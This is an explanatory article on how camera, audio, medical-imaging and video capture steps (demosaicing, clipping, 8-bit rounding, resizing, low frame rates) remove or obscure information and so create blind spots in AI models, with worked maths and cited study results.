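# Sensor and encoding artifacts as hidden sources of model blind spots

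## What happens to a scene, a sound or a text before a model receives it?

An AI model receives scenes, sounds and text only as numbers, such as brightness values from a camera, pressure readings from a microphone or codes for pieces of text. The capture chain is the series of steps between the world and those numbers. It includes sensing, processing inside the camera or scanner, rounding, compression, resizing and, for language, splitting text into tokens (pieces from a fixed list, each of which reaches the model as one number).

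Some of these steps add patterns, called artifacts, that come from the equipment rather than from what it records. Other steps erase real differences or leave them in a form that a model can hardly use. A model has a blind spot where it systematically fails to register a difference in the world.

Engineers built most capture chains for people. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) notes that imaging equipment has traditionally served human viewers and not machine learning. A photo that looks right to a person has met its designers' goal, but it may lack information a model would need. Following one picture through the capture chain shows why.

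### A photograph, from light to model input

When someone photographs a street with a phone, less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the middle. The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electric charge, and normally one photodiode supplies one pixel. A photodiode measures the amount of light but not its colour, so the manufacturer covers the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, usually in an arrangement that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. Each pixel therefore measures only one of the three colours.

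The sensor then turns charge into a number. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives 1,024 brightness levels (10 bits) for a typical phone sensor and 4,096 to 16,384 for the larger sensors of professional-style cameras. The readings also vary randomly, which is called sensor noise, partly because light arrives as separate photons. A photodiode can hold only so much charge, and once it is full, the camera records any brighter light as the maximum value, an effect called clipping.

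The camera's image signal processor (ISP), a combination of hardware and software, then turns the raw readings into a finished picture. It subtracts the small value that the sensor reports even in darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame to correct the lens's uneven brightness. It then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from the surrounding pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photo are therefore estimates, which Delbracio and colleagues suspect would shock the average buyer.

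White balance divides each colour channel by an estimate of the light's colour, so that a white wall comes out white under a yellow lamp. Colour tables make the picture more attractive, and manufacturers may tune them to regional tastes. Cameras for Asia and South America, for example, often give a slightly more vivid look than those for Europe and North America. Tone mapping compresses the sensor's 10 to 14 bits into an output of 8 to 10 (8 bits means 256 levels per colour). Noise reduction smooths away random speckle and can remove some fine detail too. Many phones apply all these steps to a merged burst of frames instead of a single exposure, and ghostly edges can appear around moving objects where the frames fail to line up.

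Finally, the phone compresses the picture, typically as a JPEG, which discards detail that people rarely notice. It saves the file with acquisition metadata, which consists of facts about how the recording was made, such as time, place and exposure.

Large images are shrunk before the model receives them. A 12-megapixel phone picture measures 4,032 by 3,024 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, gives the current limits as 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 patches per image, where each patch is a block of 28 by 28 pixels that becomes one token. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the street photo shrinks to 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, or 79 by 60 patches, which leaves about 30 per cent as many pixels as the original. On Claude models older than version 4.7, the figure is about a tenth. Other laboratories also resize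 images. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels comes to 35,344 patches on the GPT-5.6 model, which is over the limit, and to 2,500 after resizing. Claude receives the picture without the file's metadata.

The patches then enter an encoder, a network that turns an image or other input into a list of numbers for later steps. Developers often take the encoder from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks, so one encoder's blind spots can appear in many products. These encoders also capture more than a picture's content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between two images' encodings depends partly on their JPEG compression and on the model of camera that took them.

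### The same journey for a sound, a scan and a sentence

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage a fixed number of times per second (the sampling rate). The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) resamples its audio to 16,000 measurements per second, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and calculates each window's energy in 128 frequency bands. An encoder then reduces this to 25 lists of numbers per second. Many models also discard stereo. According to *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026), MOSS-Audio and Audio Flamingo Next average the channels into one, and a 2025 version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* describes the same merging for Gemini.

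A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Image encoders were not built for that range. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the medical model's encoder was trained with only 256 intensity values per colour channel. The usual solution is to show the encoder several ranges of the scale at once. In *SliceWorld* (2026), the red channel covers −1,350 to 150 HU for lung, the green −160 to 240 for soft tissue and the blue −350 to 1,150 for bone. Software clips values outside each range, rescales the rest to 0–255 and shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels. Above 1,150 HU all three channels are at their maximum, so very dense bone and a metal implant appear as the same white.

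A typed sentence goes through fewer steps than a scene or a sound before a model receives it. The keyboard produces character codes, and a tokenizer replaces runs of characters with entries from its vocabulary. The writer's tone of voice is never recorded, but the characters normally come through intact.

### Information removed, obscured and added

Any step in these chains can have three effects on the information that a model needs.

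Overexposure is a familiar way to lose information. When someone in a dim room photographs the view through a window, the bright sky fills the photodiodes to capacity and comes out uniform white. That part of the file holds no trace of any clouds, so editing can't bring them back.

Obscured information is still present but hard to use. Turn a photo on its side and every pixel survives; turning it back restores the original exactly. Yet Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on rotated images. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea an exact form. Their measure fixes a class of readers with limited abilities, V, and asks how much better the best reader in that class can predict Y with the data X than without it:

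I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the smallest average prediction error that any reader in V can reach, scored by the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. An encrypted message, for example, carries as much information as the plain text in the classical sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But its usable information is close to zero for any realistic reader.

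Cameras can add detail that was not in the scene. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) show an AI zoom changing the characters on a licence plate that the lens could not resolve. An R became an A, an M became an N, and an 8 came to look like a B. In other examples, an AI zoom altered a person's gaze and mouth, and low-light enhancement left a QR code unreadable. Masud and colleagues consider most of these additions, such as crisper edges, harmless. The licence plate is worse because the picture looks better than the one it replaced, and a viewer cannot tell from it that the letters are a guess.

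### The data processing inequality

Could a clever enough model make good what the chain has lost? For removed information, there is a strict answer. Let W be the state of the world, X the recording, and Z anything a model computes from X, whether an encoder's numbers, a caption or a diagnosis. The mutual information I(W;X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. If W can influence Z only through X, then

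I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;X)

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof is short. One can split the information that X and Z together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;Z | X) = I(W;Z) + I(W;X | Z)

Once X is known, Z adds no information about W, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so dropping both terms leaves the inequality. The same argument applies at every step of the chain, so the resized picture cannot contain more information about the street than the JPEG did.

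Suppose the photographer at the window faced a sky that was equally likely to be clear or covered in white cloud. If both skies exceed the sensor's maximum in every colour and the rest of the frame is identical, the camera writes the same file either way. Opening the file leaves the one bit of uncertainty about the sky unchanged, so I(W;X) = 0. Nothing a model computes from the file can add information about the sky, so I(W;Z) = 0, and no model of any size can identify the sky better than chance.

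Two different files can also give a model the same input. A room at noon and the same room at dusk, with a hundredth of the light, produce nearly the same pixels if the camera keeps its shutter open a hundred times longer at dusk. Only the exposure time in the metadata separates the two photos, so a model that receives no metadata cannot distinguish them.

The inequality still allows good guesses. Most pictures with a white sky contain other evidence of the weather, such as wet pavement or hard shadows, and that evidence is part of X. A model can also draw on its world model, the internal picture of how things are that it has learned from its data. If cloud were four times as common as clear sky, a model that always answered "cloudy" would be right 80 per cent of the time with no information from the file. So a high score alone does not show that a model detected the thing in question. The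 inequality also covers only information that arrives through X, so if the user types that it was overcast, that sentence has to count as part of X.

Some steps lose no information, because software can rebuild the input X exactly from the output Z. Cutting a picture into patches only regroups its pixels, and a tokenizer that can reproduce the exact text removes nothing from it. Such steps can harm a model only by making information harder to use.

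A processing step that can only lose information may still help a classifier. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that the best possible classifier does at least as well on the original data as on any processed version. Real classifiers, though, learn from limited examples. The paper studies one that assigns each point to whichever of two classes has the nearer average, as estimated from the training examples. The processing step discards dimensions in which the classes do not differ. With 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples per class and averages two standard deviations apart, the paper's formula gives an error rate of about 38 per cent. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions first lowers the error to about 24 per cent. With unlimited examples, both versions would reach 16 per cent. The paper also proves that, when the classes have equal numbers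 of examples, this processing helps for any finite number of training examples.

A camera's noise reduction might well help a model. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing adds no information and only makes existing information more usable. Discarding information can help when it is useless for the question being asked, but a camera or a general-purpose encoder discards it before anyone knows what the question will be.

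### Why ordinary tests miss these effects

Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training, and that data has normally come through the same capture chain as the rest. Anything the chain removed is therefore missing from the test data too, and from the correct answers if people wrote them by looking at the same files. If the chain added a pattern, it is in both the training and test data, and a model that relies on it scores well. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about, is called a shortcut.

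Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created the problem deliberately in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and randomly assigned each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They then re-saved the training pictures, giving a chosen share their own class's settings and the rest a random combination, and trained a new classifier for each share. As the share grew, accuracy rose on test pictures re-saved by the same rule. On the original test pictures, it held steady at small shares and then dropped. A developer with only the re-saved test pictures would have seen accuracy rise and missed the drop.

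The natural link between class and settings in ImageNet measures 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.8 in the experiment when 80 per cent of pictures carry their class's settings. The experiment therefore shows how a test can mislead, but gives less evidence of how badly ordinary training suffers.

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, exposes such a shortcut. Oala and colleagues describe how a camera can cause one. A raw reading x passes through processing Φ to give the finished picture v = Φ(x), and the model receives only v. Changing the camera or its settings changes Φ, so the pictures follow a different distribution even though the world has not changed. Most researchers start from the finished colour picture, and Oala and colleagues complain that work on robustness has routinely treated Φ as a black box.

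Changing cameras does much less to show what information the chain has removed. If every camera in use clips a bright sky, swapping one for another does not reveal the loss. Detecting it would require comparing the pictures with a separate measurement of the same sky.

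## What do sensor noise and 8-bit images hide from a model?

Clipping can erase all the detail in a bright sky, but most losses are partial. A tumour may be only slightly brighter than the tissue around it, or a moth slightly darker than the wall it rests on. Whether such a difference reaches a model depends on the random variation in the sensor's readings and the spacing between the brightness levels the file can store.

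### Photon noise and read noise

Photons reach a sensor independently, so two identical exposures of the same wall give different counts. If we divide an exposure into a million tiny moments, each with the same small chance p of delivering a photon to a given pixel, the average count is N = 1,000,000 × p. The variance is N × (1 − p), which is nearly N because p is small, so the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about √N. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average is typically off by about 10, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. A pixel that averages 10,000 photons is typically off by about 100, which gives a ratio of 100. Only more light improves the ratio, and doubling the ratio takes four times as much light.

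Suppose a moth reflects 5 per cent less light than the wall behind it. In a dim photo with 100 photons per pixel, the moth is 5 photons darker and the noise is 10, so no single pixel can reveal it. At 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 500 and the noise is 100. A model can partly compensate for dim light by averaging pixels, because the noise in an average of n pixels falls by a factor of √n. If the moth covers 400 pixels of the dim photo, the noise in its average is only 0.5 photons and the moth stands out. If it covers four pixels, the noise is 5 photons, as large as the difference, so dim light hides small, faint objects first.

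The electronics also add an error, called read noise, that does not depend on the light. Each detected photon frees one electron, and the variances of independent errors add, so a pixel that detects N photons with a read noise of r electrons has a total noise of √(N + r²) electrons. For r = 5, a pixel with 100 electrons has a noise of 11.2, only slightly more than the 10 it would have without read noise. A pixel with 9 electrons has a noise of 5.8 instead of 3, which lowers its signal-to-noise ratio from 3 to about 1.5.

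### Clipping at both ends

The three colour channels fill up at different rates, so a bright area may clip in one but not in another. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of object detection on unprocessed sensor data, shows a scene in which the red channel still outlines objects where the green channel is close to its limit. A greyscale copy made mostly from green would lose those outlines.

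Files can also clip at the dark end. After the camera subtracts its black level, noisy readings of a truly black area scatter around zero, and a format without negative numbers stores every negative reading as zero. This raises the area's average by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. It also shrinks a faint difference between two nearly black areas to about half its real size, and averaging doesn't correct this.

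### Rounding from 12 bits to 8

A file's bit depth sets its number of brightness levels, 4,096 for 12 bits and 256 for 8. If the levels are Δ apart and the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, the rounding error e spreads evenly from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. Its variance is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12

with the integral running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. Going from 12 bits to 8 merges 16 neighbouring levels into one, so Δ is 16 and the standard deviation of the error is 16/√12, or 4.6 of the original levels.

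Suppose healthy tissue in an X-ray has a pixel value of 2,000 and a faint shadow beside it has a value of 2,010. A converter that divides by 16 and drops the remainder turns both into 125, which erases the shadow. If the values had been 2,010 and 2,020, the converter would have produced 125 and 126. A difference of 10 disappears for six of the sixteen possible remainders of the lower value and becomes a difference of 1 for the other ten.

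Noise can keep the shadow detectable, provided it enters before the rounding. Without noise, every pixel of tissue and every pixel of shadow reads 125, and averaging a thousand of them still gives 125. If the 12-bit readings vary with a standard deviation of 16 levels, which is one step of the 8-bit file, pixels in both areas spread across values such as 124, 125 and 126, and the shadow pixels take the higher values more often. The two averages then differ by 10/16 of a step, which is the true difference. Over 400 pixels in each area, the uncertainty in that difference is about 0.07 of a step, so a model that pools the area can detect the shadow easily. Audio and image engineers sometimes add noise on purpose for this reason, which they call dithering.

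A camera that smooths away noise before rounding to 8 bits can therefore flatten a gentle gradient into bands. The banded image looks cleaner than the noisy version, which still contained the gradient.

The same reasoning explains why 8 bits often suffice for ordinary photographs. If a photodiode holds 10,000 electrons and its range is divided into 255 equal steps, each step is about 39 electrons. Near white, photon noise is 100 electrons, or two and a half steps, and rounding adds almost nothing to it. In a shadow of 100 electrons, the noise is only 10 electrons, a quarter of a step, and rounding becomes the main limit. Tone mapping gives the shadows finer steps. If the stored value follows the square root of the electron count, photon noise is about 1.3 steps at nearly every brightness, and rounding increases it by only 2 or 3 per cent. Real tone curves follow this rule only roughly, and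 noise reduction changes the calculation. Still, an 8-bit file with a suitable curve can retain most of the information in the captured light, whereas equal steps may lose much of the shadow detail.

### Choosing a brightness window

Radiologists get around limited levels with windows, brightness ranges like the three that prepare a CT scan for an encoder. A window with centre WL and width WW has the limits L = WL − WW/2 and U = WL + WW/2, and it changes each pixel value x to

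window(x) = min(max(x, L), U)

A window with a centre of 2,000 and a width of 1,000 uses the 256 levels of an 8-bit file to cover only the readings from 1,500 to 2,500. Each level then spans about four original readings instead of 16, and the faint shadow differs from the tissue by two or three levels. Everything below 1,500 becomes the same black, and everything above 2,500 the same white. The window has to be applied before the rounding, because applying it to an 8-bit file only spreads the 63 or so levels in that range further apart.

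### How much the lost levels cost in practice

In *WindowNet*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) trained the same standard network on 8-bit and 12-bit versions of chest X-rays to recognise 14 labels such as pneumonia and fracture. The X-rays came from MIMIC, a collection of 377,110 images from 65,379 patients that keeps the original 12 bits. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The mean AUC was 0.759 with 8 bits and 0.772 with 12. AUC was higher with 12 bits for 12 of the 14 labels, with the largest gains for fracture (0.664 to 0.710) and pneumonia (0.659 to 0.698).

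This evidence is modest because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap for every label and all the data come from one institution. A paired test might have found a difference, since both models scored the same kind of images, but Wollek and colleagues gave no p-values because they considered the work exploratory.

Their windowing results are larger but harder to interpret. The best of 75 fixed windows reached 0.775, and no single window was best for every label. A network that learned 14 windows reached 0.812. The same network without the clipping step reached 0.790, and adding random changes of contrast and brightness during training raised that to 0.804. Much of the apparent gain over the 8-bit model therefore came from something other than windows. The confidence interval for fractures is also more than twice as wide for these later networks as for the 8-bit one (0.19 against 0.08),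 which suggests that the test cases or labels differed. Comparing the 14-window network with the augmented network without clipping (0.804) is therefore more reliable than comparing it with the 8-bit model (0.759).

In *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection*, Añez, Conti and colleagues (2025) first exported their mammograms as 8-bit PNG files for convenience and saw validation performance drop compared with the original medical files. Performance recovered when they exported 16-bit PNGs instead. They give no figures for the drop or the recovery, so the case is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

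For outlining cells, by contrast, 8-bit images worked about as well as 16-bit ones. Ounissi, Latouche and Racoceanu (2023), in *PhagoStat a scalable and interpretable end to end framework*, trained the same network twice on a public microscopy set, with the same random seeds, changing only the bit depth. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1, was 0.9642 with 16 bits and 0.9621 with 8. On their own images of immune cells from the brain, the 8-bit network did very slightly better. They also measured the mean square of the rounding error, which was 1.37 millionths on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 1.27 millionths expected from the formula Δ²/12 for steps of 1/256.

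The effect of rounding to 8 bits depends partly on how faint the target is. In the microscopy set, a fluorescent cell is much brighter than its background, so its outline survives coarse levels. A hairline fracture or a small pneumonia can differ from its surroundings by only a few levels. The studies also scaled their images differently. Ounissi and colleagues stretched the brightness to the full 16-bit range before rounding, so none of the 256 levels covered values that never occurred. Dividing every 12-bit reading by 16 leaves levels unused whenever the image fills only part of the range. Noise and image size probably matter too. The two X-ray studies shrank their images to 224 by 224 pixels, and where shrinking averages many noisy pixels, it can recover part of a difference that rounding had blurred. All of these gaps are small enough that the usual variation between training runs could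 account for some of them.

Sound follows a similar pattern. In *Pareto Data Framework* (2024), accuracy on the TESS dataset rose sharply between 4 and 8 bits and levelled off after 10. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, it kept rising with no clear plateau. The right bit depth depends on the task, and a developer who has only 8-bit files can't test whether more bits would help.

### What happens when the camera's settings change

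Rounding to 8 bits works the same way in every photo, but the amount of light captured varies. A slower shutter collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also collects more photons but narrows the range of distances in focus. A higher ISO brightens the picture by amplifying the reading, without collecting more photons. Auto exposure sets all three to suit a human viewer.

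For years, researchers mostly tested such effects by altering finished pictures, as in the older benchmark ImageNet-C. Oala and colleagues object that noise added this way differs from sensor noise, which passes through the whole ISP. There, demosaicing mixes the noise between neighbouring pixels, and tone mapping changes its strength with brightness. Adding noise to a finished picture may therefore create an image that no camera could produce.

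Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* by showing 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them with a real camera. They took about 202,000 photos with different ISO, shutter and aperture settings, with the room lights on and off. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, recognised 86.3 per cent of the original pictures but only 32.2 per cent of the auto-exposure photos. It reached 80.1 per cent at the best manual setting, which the researchers chose afterwards by accuracy. Larger models lost less. DINOv2-g, the largest they tested, scored 94.7 per cent on the originals, 84.3 per cent with auto exposure and 94.2 per cent at its best setting.

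Training on digitally altered images did not prepare ResNet-50 for changes in camera settings. Two strong digital augmentation methods raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7 to 57.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4 to 49.1 per cent. Replacing half the training images with photos taken at varied camera settings raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6 to 55.8 per cent.

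Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen in a dark room may not behave like real objects under a lamp. Their follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), replaced the screen with surfaces that give off no light of their own and used six lighting conditions, for 192,000 photos in all. Auto exposure did even worse there. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 90.7 per cent on the original images and 34.2 per cent on the auto-exposure photos. The researchers' system, Lens, photographs a scene at up to 27 settings and keeps the photo on which the model is most confident, which raised the average to 59.8 per cent. Some of the chosen photos looked far too dark or too bright to a person. Taking all 27 photos requires 2.41 seconds. A faster version that uses only short exposures requires 0.16 seconds, but on this dataset it reduced the accuracy gain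 for one small model, EfficientNet-B0, by about eight percentage points.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared repairing photos afterwards in software with the other options for CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text. CLIP scored 87.6 per cent on the original pictures.

| What CLIP received | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (no screen) |
|---|---|---|
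| Auto-exposure photos, model unchanged | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Auto-exposure photos, best method of adapting the model afterwards | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| The photo at the most confident setting | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| A vote over photos at several settings | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Digitally brightening or darkening the auto-exposure photos did not help either. Im and colleagues conclude that adaptation after capture cannot recover what the sensor lost. By the data processing inequality, this must be true of any information the photo no longer contains, but the table does not show how much information that is. Training on real photos recovered about six points for ResNet-50, so part of the loss comes from information that is still in the photo and that a better-prepared model can use. The voting method also starts from as many as 27 photos of the scene, which together capture far more light than one. It needs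 the scene to stay still across those photos, and Im and colleagues recommend it for static scenes such as surveillance, inspection and surgery.

### Raw sensor data instead of a finished picture

Detectors trained directly on raw sensor data usually perform worse than those trained on finished pictures, even though the raw data contain at least as much information as the picture the ISP makes from them by clipping, smoothing and rounding. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Raw values in dim scenes crowd into a narrow band near black, whereas tone mapping spreads them out. Most detectors also start from networks pretrained on finished pictures, and raw data differ from what those networks were trained on.

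The differences between raw and processed input can be small. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) tested a detector on low-light PASCAL RAW photographs, using mean average precision, a score up to 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms. The detector scored 80.3 on plain raw data, 81.9 on pictures from a conventional ISP, and 82.5 when a trainable module adjusted the raw data for it. In a test with heavy sensor noise, the three scores were 86.2, 86.3 and 86.8. Two neural ISPs did much worse than the conventional one in low light, at 71.9 and 70.9, so replacing the ISP with a learned one does not guarantee a better input.

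*RAWild* (2026) reports bigger gains on a different task, labelling every pixel of a scene. On underexposed images, one network scored 0.203 on plain raw data and 0.287 with a module designed for raw input, and a stronger network improved from 0.365 to 0.408. The images come from ADE20K, a collection of finished photographs, so the raw versions are presumably reconstructions. If so, they contain nothing that the original cameras discarded, and the module helps only by presenting the same information in a more usable form.

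Data described as "raw" may not have the sensor's full bit depth. *Dark-ISP* (2025), which works directly with high-bit-depth sensor data, notes that some earlier methods first rounded their data to 8 bits. Experiments on the rounded data cannot show how much the extra levels help.

*Allegory of the Cave* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model that answers questions about images. It adapts the open model Qwen3-VL to take colour images derived from raw data, with brightness still proportional to the light. The adapted model, PRISM-VL, also receives the ISO, exposure time and aperture, which help distinguish a room at dusk from the same room at noon. On 2,183 test questions weighted towards difficult lighting, another language model judged 82.66 per cent of PRISM-VL's answers correct, 4.46 percentage points more than for Qwen3-VL with ordinary images.

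That gain comes from the whole PRISM-VL package, including its training on 150,000 question-and-answer examples built from the same kind of photographs. On BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how well an answer matches the wording of a reference answer, a small PRISM-VL beat a Qwen3-VL four times its size by 0.517 to 0.347 on poorly lit scenes and by 0.508 to 0.372 on reading text. The margin was much narrower, 0.605 to 0.565, on questions about how objects relate to one another, where exposure should matter less. This pattern suggests that the light itself contributed to the larger gains. Some of the smaller gain probably reflects practice at giving the expected kind of answer.

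## What does a model miss when the world is sampled too slowly or too coarsely?

More light and finer brightness levels improve each sensor reading, but a sensor still takes readings only at certain moments and points. A camera may record 30 frames a second, and software often discards most of them before a model receives the video. The model gets information about an event between the remaining frames only if those frames contain some trace of it.

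### The sampling theorem and aliasing

The sampling theorem sets out when readings are enough. Any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If none of those waves repeats B or more times a second, readings at a sampling rate f_s of at least 2B determine the signal completely. For a signal x with a reading at each time n/f_s, the curve between the readings is

x(t) = Σ x(n/f_s) · sinc(f_s·t − n), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu)

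Each reading contributes a ripple that peaks at the time of that reading and is zero at the times of all the others. Added together, the ripples rebuild the whole curve. The readings can only represent frequencies up to half the sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency.

Waves above the Nyquist frequency appear in the readings as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a camera running at 10 frames a second films a lamp that flashes 9 times a second, with an exposure much shorter than each flash. The lamp goes through 0.9 of a cycle between frames, so each frame catches it at a point a tenth of a cycle earlier than the last frame did, and the pattern repeats every ten frames. If the lamp is lit for half of each cycle, the video shows five lit frames and then five dark ones, as it would for a lamp that flashed once a second.

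The same thing happens to any wave of frequency f, because for whole numbers n

cos(2πfn/f_s) = cos(2πn − 2πfn/f_s) = cos(2π(f_s − f)n/f_s)

When a sensor samples at a rate f_s, waves at frequencies f and f_s − f produce identical readings, so no model can tell them apart from the readings alone. This effect, called aliasing, can make a fast flicker look like a slow flash. Many LED lamps flicker too fast for the eye to see, and a car's camera can record them as flashing slowly. The camera may also distort moving objects because it reads its rows one after another.

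Engineers prevent aliasing by filtering out everything above the Nyquist frequency before sampling. Microphone circuits do this routinely. Cameras do it only partly, through the blur of a long exposure. Software that lowers a video's frame rate usually does no filtering, because it simply keeps every tenth or thirtieth frame.

A video can miss a brief event entirely. If the event lasts d seconds and the system takes r frames a second, the chance that at least one frame catches it is d × r, up to a maximum of 1. A 0.3-second event therefore has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in a video at one frame a second, and a 60 per cent chance at two.

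Developers accept low frame rates because higher ones cost more. *LazySloth* (Mukherjee, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an hour of video at one frame a second already produces thousands of frames and hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a 24-second clip cost an average of about 3 cents at one frame a second and about 35 cents at 16.

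### Which way is the escalator going?

In *The Escalator Problem*, Zhang (2025) showed leading models videos of escalators and asked which way the escalators were moving, a question a blind person might well ask an assistant. The models often guessed wrong or replied that they could not perceive motion. Zhang attributes these failures to frame sampling, noting that a model limited to 64 frames sees a five-minute video at about one frame every five seconds.

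Sampling too slowly can make motion appear to have the wrong direction or speed. Suppose an escalator moves up at half a metre a second and its steps are 0.4 metres deep, so that 1.25 steps pass each second. At two frames a second, it advances 0.625 of a step between frames. Because the steps look alike, the frames fit a retreat of 0.375 of a step equally well. The smaller movement is the more natural interpretation, so the escalator seems to go down. At one frame a second, it advances 1.25 steps between frames, which looks like a quarter of a step upwards. The direction is right by coincidence, but the apparent speed is a fifth of the true speed. The correct motion can be inferred from the steps alone only above 2.5 frames a second.

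Below the Nyquist limit, doubling the frame rate can make a model's answer worse. But a mark on the handrail or a passenger on the steps would settle the question at any of these rates. Zhang's evidence is also only a few example conversations, which don't show how often models fail or whether faster sampling would fix the failures.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 short videos, each with a question that a viewer can answer only by catching a brief event, such as how many throwing stars a game character throws. In a sample of 300 questions, the median event lasted 0.54 seconds. People answered 84.3 per cent correctly on 200 of the questions, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, reached 39.6 per cent on the full set. The comparison is slightly harsh on the models because they had to pick the right option under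 every ordering of a multiple-choice question, but only about a quarter of the questions were multiple choice.

Liu and colleagues then tested four models at several frame rates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 1 frame a second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
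| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

Both Gemini models gained about ten points by five frames a second and little or nothing after that. The two Qwen models received each video as a list of at most 64 still frames at the lowest rate and 128 at the others. At 16 frames a second, 128 frames cover only eight seconds, and about half the videos are longer. The software dropped more frames from those videos to stay within the limit, so the last column does not show how the Qwen models would perform at a true 16 frames a second.

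Two reviewers looked at the frames that five of the models had received for the 300 sampled questions. At one frame a second, the frames showed only 42 to 44 per cent of the events needed for the answers. Some frames fell inside an event without showing what happened, since one picture of a ball in the air does not show its direction. At eight frames a second, the frames showed 90 to 97 per cent of the events. For the four models with publicly released weights, the reviewers judged that the frames held enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but the models answered only 21 to 32 per cent of those correctly.

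At that rate, missing evidence could explain at most 22 failures per model, while each model gave roughly 190 to 230 wrong answers when the evidence was present. The reviewers knew the correct answers, which may have made the evidence look clearer than it was, but they would have had to misjudge most of the questions to reverse the conclusion.

The models did use some of the evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the frames that showed the events, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B on the 300 questions fell from 30.7 to 15.7 per cent, and two other models lost between 8 and 11 points. Shuffling the frames cut Qwen's accuracy on counting questions from 21.4 to 11.0 per cent but made no real difference on questions about whether something had happened. The models were also poor at identifying when the relevant events took place. Their answers matched the true times with a score below 15 per cent,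 although at least one frame fell inside about 97 per cent of the events.

Liu and colleagues tested two methods that pick the frames most relevant to the question, and neither consistently beat evenly spaced frames. Three models that received every frame of the original video correctly answered only 9, 5 and 13 of 43 questions.

### Motion that no single frame contains

The videos in *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) separate the two problems more sharply. Each frame looks like random black and white speckle. The speckle drifts one way inside the outline of a word or object and the opposite way outside it. A person watching the video sees the shape at once, but it disappears when the video pauses.

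Six people identified about 98 per cent of the 451 videos, and all 29 models scored zero. The newest models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025.

Frame rate matters here for people as well. In a smaller test, their accuracy was about 95 per cent at 20 or 30 frames a second, 59 per cent at 10, 13 per cent at 5 and zero at 1. A model's failure at one frame a second is therefore weak evidence about its abilities. But Upadhyay and colleagues also tested four models, including GPT-4o, at up to 30 frames a second, and all four still scored zero. Training two models on 400 of the videos did not help.

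The shapes the models missed were still in the frames. Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard algorithm to estimate how each part of the picture moved between frames, then drew the boundaries between the two directions of motion onto the speckle. Qwen2-VL-7B then identified 51.5 per cent of the videos and GPT-4o 59.1 per cent, but both stayed below 4 per cent on the moving scenes, where the boundaries were fragmented.

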